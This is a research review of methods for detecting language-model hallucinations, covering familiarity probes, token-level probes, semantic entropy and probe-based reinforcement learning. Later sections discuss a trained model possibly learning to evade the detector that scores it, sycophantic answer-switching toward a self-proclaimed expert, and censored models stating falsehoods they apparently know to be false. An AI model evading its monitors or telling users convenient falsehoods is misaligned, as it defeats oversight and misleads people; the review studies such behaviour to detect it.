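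A nearly perfect internal signal that a name is familiar is still weak evidence that the model knows the facts about that person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model. But when all five sampled answers had to be correct, the models got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes right, from smallest to largest. A more lenient marking scheme gave 6, 16, 24 and 33, partly because the strict one penalised answers that ran out of space. The small models often identified the right person but added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models declined to answer a total of two times.

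Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the answer, which would be closer to self-knowledge than a signal about the name. They searched for latents whose strength just before the answer differed between questions a chat model had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73. That is well above chance, but given one right and one wrong answer, the latent would still rank the right one as more doubtful about a quarter of the time. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about things that are unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

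The team had removed refusals before running this search, which was a good precaution. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that existing detectors are best at catching answers in which the model already says it doesn't know, which are not hallucinations. Detectors that rely on uncertainty did worse on confabulations, where the wording expresses no doubt. Among the uncertainty signals, those from internal states did best on confabulations, which is some reason to keep studying internal states.

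*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that models have linear directions for whether they are about to recall a particular fact correctly, and that these directions still work when the surrounding text changes. If so, models represent more than whether a name is familiar. This leaves open whether the directions track the truth of the answer or only the process of recalling something.

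Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal signal mostly reflects recall. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model might give Chicago as his birthplace when the right answer is Honolulu. The model is drawing on a real association, and the computation looks much like the recall of a true fact.

To test this, they blocked attention from the name to later tokens and measured how much the predicted answer changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers do on average, and an unassociated one otherwise. In Llama 3 8B, probes distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUC for associated ones was only 0.58 to 0.69. Some of this gap comes from how the team defined the groups,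 since they used attention to the name and one of the probes reads that attention. But probes on the name's own activation and on the last token of the prompt showed the same gap.

Training the model to decline also worked less well for associated hallucinations. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined 82% of new cases of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated ones, it declined only 33% of new cases. Associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A safeguard based on familiarity would therefore tend to miss errors about the subjects people probably ask about most.

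On this evidence, the conference abstract's wording is fair only if "self-knowledge" means an estimate of whether the model is likely to recall facts about a name. The signals for individual answers are weaker, and they are weakest when the model confidently recalls the wrong thing. But Cheang and colleagues tested only two models on short factual completions, and with an AUC of 0.69, the signals may still carry some information about truth.

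A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the right one is missing, either. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could read it there although the model went on to choose another token. They describe the choice by a margin:

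M = (final score of the correct token) − (final score of its strongest rival)

If Honolulu scores 8 and Chicago scores 9, M is −1 and the model begins with Chicago, even if Honolulu was readable earlier. In most of the models, raising the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers made it the highest-scoring token in more than half of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a readable first token does not show that the model could have given the full answer.

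## Can invented details be detected as a model writes them?

A model can recognise a name and still invent a date for it, so a signal that it recognises the name cannot show which parts of a long answer to trust. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained detectors on individual details. The detectors score each token as the model writes it, without sampling extra answers or searching the web.

The team focused on entities such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations. These are easy to label because they usually take up only a few tokens, whereas a broader claim, such as why a treaty failed, may span a whole sentence.

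### Labels and probes

The team built LongFact++, a set of prompts designed to get answers full of specific details that can be checked. It is ten times as large as an earlier set, LongFact, which tended to produce vague answers. LongFact++ has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, plus prompts about notable people, landmark US court cases and research topics that call for references.

Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. An entity had to be right in context, so a real year attached to the wrong event counted as not supported. Claude occasionally flagged text that was not in the answer, so the team discarded any entity that did not match the answer word for word. This process produced about 25,000 training samples from five models.

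The simplest detector is the linear probe introduced earlier, p = σ(w·h + b), which gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes that someone was "born in 2002" and the year is wrong. With invented numbers, the probe might score the three words 0.04, 0.10 and 0.85. The entity takes its highest token score:

max(0.04, 0.10, 0.85) = 0.85

The average would be only 0.33, because "born" and "in" would look much the same in a true sentence.

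A linear probe can only read what the activations already contain. The team's stronger detector also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's existing weight matrices, and B and A are much thinner matrices that take little training. The adapters can change the activations so that invented details are easier to detect. But the model also uses those activations to choose its next word, so its answers may change too. In Llama 3.1 8B, unrestricted adapters lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 70.9% to 63.4%. A judge model rated the altered model's answers better than the original's only 35.9% of the time.

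The researchers addressed this by penalising changes in the model's next-token predictions during training. With a moderate penalty, MMLU accuracy was 71.2% and the judge preferred the altered model 52.8% of the time. The detector's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

Claude's labels are not fully reliable. Human checkers agreed with them on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. To measure how many errors Claude missed, the team had a model plant 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered text. Details that a model invents on its own are probably harder to check than altered Wikipedia facts. Claude also labelled the test answers, so the results partly measure agreement with its imperfect labels. Using Claude Opus 4 as the judge changed the AUC by only about 0.01, but two Claude models may well make similar mistakes.

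### How well the detectors work

The main rival was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it tries again. For each entity, the team cut the answer off just before it and had the model write ten continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped these by meaning, and the score is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. If all ten mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is about 0.69.

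People now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by OATML, the Oxford group that developed the semantic entropy method. The method targets only answers that vary arbitrarily. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its developers, warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that it won't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time.

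These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The advantage is clearest in long answers. One likely reason is that a long answer can continue with many different true statements, so varied continuations do not necessarily mean the model is guessing. The medical result is also encouraging because the team did not train the probes on HealthBench.

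The MATH result is more surprising because the team had trained the probes only on factual answers. Mathematical solutions have no entities to label, so the team tested whether the highest token score in each solution predicted a wrong final answer. It did, which suggests that the probes detect something broader than invented names and dates. But their advantage over semantic entropy was less consistent on MATH. In Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy and the linear probe both scored about 0.85.

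The TriviaQA figures probably overstate how well detection works, because the team removed borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. Even so, in the 8B model a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token scored 0.94, against 0.92 for the linear probe. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a larger gap in the same direction on 500 TriviaQA questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's confidence in its own words scored 0.75 and a probe 0.67. They had far less training data and looked only at the first few tokens of the answer, so their result is weak evidence about long answers, but it suggests trying confidence first on short ones.

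Probes trained on short answers don't transfer well to long ones, though short answers take much less work to label. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

### What happens after a warning

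An AUC of 0.90 sounds better than the detector would feel in use. On long answers, the LoRA probes catch about 70% of invented entities if they are allowed to flag 10% of genuine ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 20 are invented:

- Invented: 20 × 0.70 = 14 caught and 6 missed.
- Genuine: 80 × 0.10 = 8 false alarms.

So 14 of the 22 warnings are right. If a better model invented only 5 of the 100, the same detector would catch 3 or 4 and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

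The team tested one use of the warnings on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and said that it didn't know. Without the detector, Llama 3.3 70B answered about 21 of every 100 questions correctly and 55 incorrectly, and declined the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it answered about 10 correctly and 9 incorrectly. The detector removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues concluded that the method is not ready for deployment because reducing hallucinations meaningfully also loses too many correct answers.

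That verdict applies to a system that abandons its answer when it gets a warning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire had the model reconsider instead. They used LongFact++ to train two probes on Gemma 3 12B, one to find entities and the other to estimate whether each is invented. After a warning, the model keeps, retracts or corrects the detail. During training, further probes score its retractions and corrections, and those scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

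The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from putting the corrections into the text, which made the model hallucinate less in the rest of the answer. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the trained model hallucinating less even without the probes. Without corrections, the trained model made about as many claims as before training (63.4 per answer, against 63.6), so its improvement didn't come simply from saying less. These results used the best of 32 attempts at each correction. For the first 300 training steps, scoring with probes cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

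A model trained on a detector's scores could learn to evade the detector. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could influence the scores only through the text it wrote. They found no sign that it had learned to evade the probes, but acknowledge that it might with more training. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any errors it tends to miss would affect both, although the team also checked samples by hand.

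Their live results also show how much worse a detector can do when it has to find the entities itself. When Gemini marked where each entity began and ended, the probe for invented entities had an AUC of 0.94. Without those marks, 85% of the system's warnings were right, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues also scored entities that Claude had already marked, so their long-answer figures don't count false alarms on the words between entities.

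Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. They studied models that route each token to a few of many small subnetworks, and used signals such as how uncertain the routing was. Their detector reached an AUC of up to 0.91 for detecting whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 0.76 for identifying which tokens were hallucinated.

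Some errors involve no invented entity. For example, a model may write that a real academy elected a real scientist when no such election took place. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues list false relations as a gap in their method. They also did not train it to catch faulty reasoning or contradictions with a document supplied by the user.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to detect reasoning errors from the text alone. The training data were mathematical solutions in which other models had marked the mistakes. The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 64 out of 100 at locating errors in one set of problems, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than 50 times its size, scored 55. The score combines the share of faulty tokens that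 are flagged with the share of flagged tokens that are faulty.

### What the probe reads

Obeso and colleagues concluded that their probes mostly capture signs of factuality that models share. They took LoRA probes trained on one model's answers and tested them on answers by four other models. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own answers. The probe's model did not write the other answers, so its activations could not contain any awareness the writing model had of making something up. The result therefore counts against the possibility that the probes depend on such awareness.

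But the judgement still seems to depend on what the reading model knows. Probes on larger models worked better, and all the probes did worse on text written by larger models. The team suggests that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm an obscure but true detail. If so, the probe measures something like how well a detail fits what the reading model has learned. When a model reads its own writing, a detail that fits poorly may well be one it doesn't know, but the probe can work without the model representing that ignorance as its own.

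Other teams have also detected hallucinations by having one model read another's text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation, and also worked when smaller models read the text. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh and Paudel, 2026) used small open models to check text from any source, including closed models such as GPT-4. The seven reader models differed by only 2.3 percentage points of AUC, although the largest was 18 times the size of the smallest. This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' finding that larger readers have an advantage, but some of Singh and Paudel's measures track attention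 to a source document, and checking a claim against a document takes less stored knowledge than spotting a false date.

If the probes detect how well a detail fits learned associations, they should be worse at detecting errors that fit well, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues found this weakness in probes on short answers. Such errors made up only about 16% of the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, so a detector could miss many of them and still have a good overall AUC. Obeso and colleagues found similar performance across kinds of entity, such as dates and people, but did not compare errors by cause.

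It is also unclear whether the signal helps cause hallucinations. Roy and colleagues steered seven small models along the direction that separated right from wrong answers, but corrected no errors. They steered at only one token and one layer, so a broader intervention might do better. The test was also demanding, because steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned, and answering "I don't know" would have counted as a failure.

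### Why an invention detector is not a lie detector

The idea that a model has a general signal for truth predates these probes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how this could arise from predicting text. True statements tend to appear near other true ones, so recognising that a passage has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. Their toy model first memorised facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

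If there were one such direction, it might reveal lies as well as mistakes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic and fiction. They mostly failed on sycophantic lies (AUC about 0.55), in which the model answered a science or mathematics question one way, then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed expertise. Some of these switches may have been sincere deference to an expert, which would make them hard to detect as lies. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the model's activations did contain the information, and a detector evidently needs examples of the kind of dishonesty it is meant to detect.

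The hallucination probes had no such examples. Their labels record whether the web supports a detail, regardless of what the model believed. The probes may flag a deliberately wrong date, but they would flag an honest mistake the same way. They could also miss a lie that contains no false detail, such as a list of real dates that omits the one that matters.

Studying lies requires a model that has learned the truth but says something else. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), which Nanda also supervised, looks for this behavior in Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally answer correctly. After the team fine-tuned one of them to be honest about unrelated subjects, the share of relevant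 facts it revealed over ten attempts per question rose from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of those facts, so the model must already have learned them.

The team then tried to detect the false answers. Prompting the model to judge its own answer, as if another model had written it, worked almost as well as prompting an uncensored model. A linear probe took less compute and was nearly as accurate on one of the two models, but worse on the other. The team trained it on pairs of identical replies, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. They scored these methods on whether answers were false, and inferred from the occasional correct answers that the models contained the correct information. Those correct answers are good evidence of suppressed knowledge, but they don't establish that every false answer was a lie.

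Obeso and colleagues had also asked models to judge whether sentences in their own answers contained hallucinations. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones, and training the models for the task barely helped. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so they can only be compared loosely. But the difference between their results makes sense if the censored models still had the facts they were hiding and could check their answers against them, while a model that has invented a citation may have no facts to check it against.
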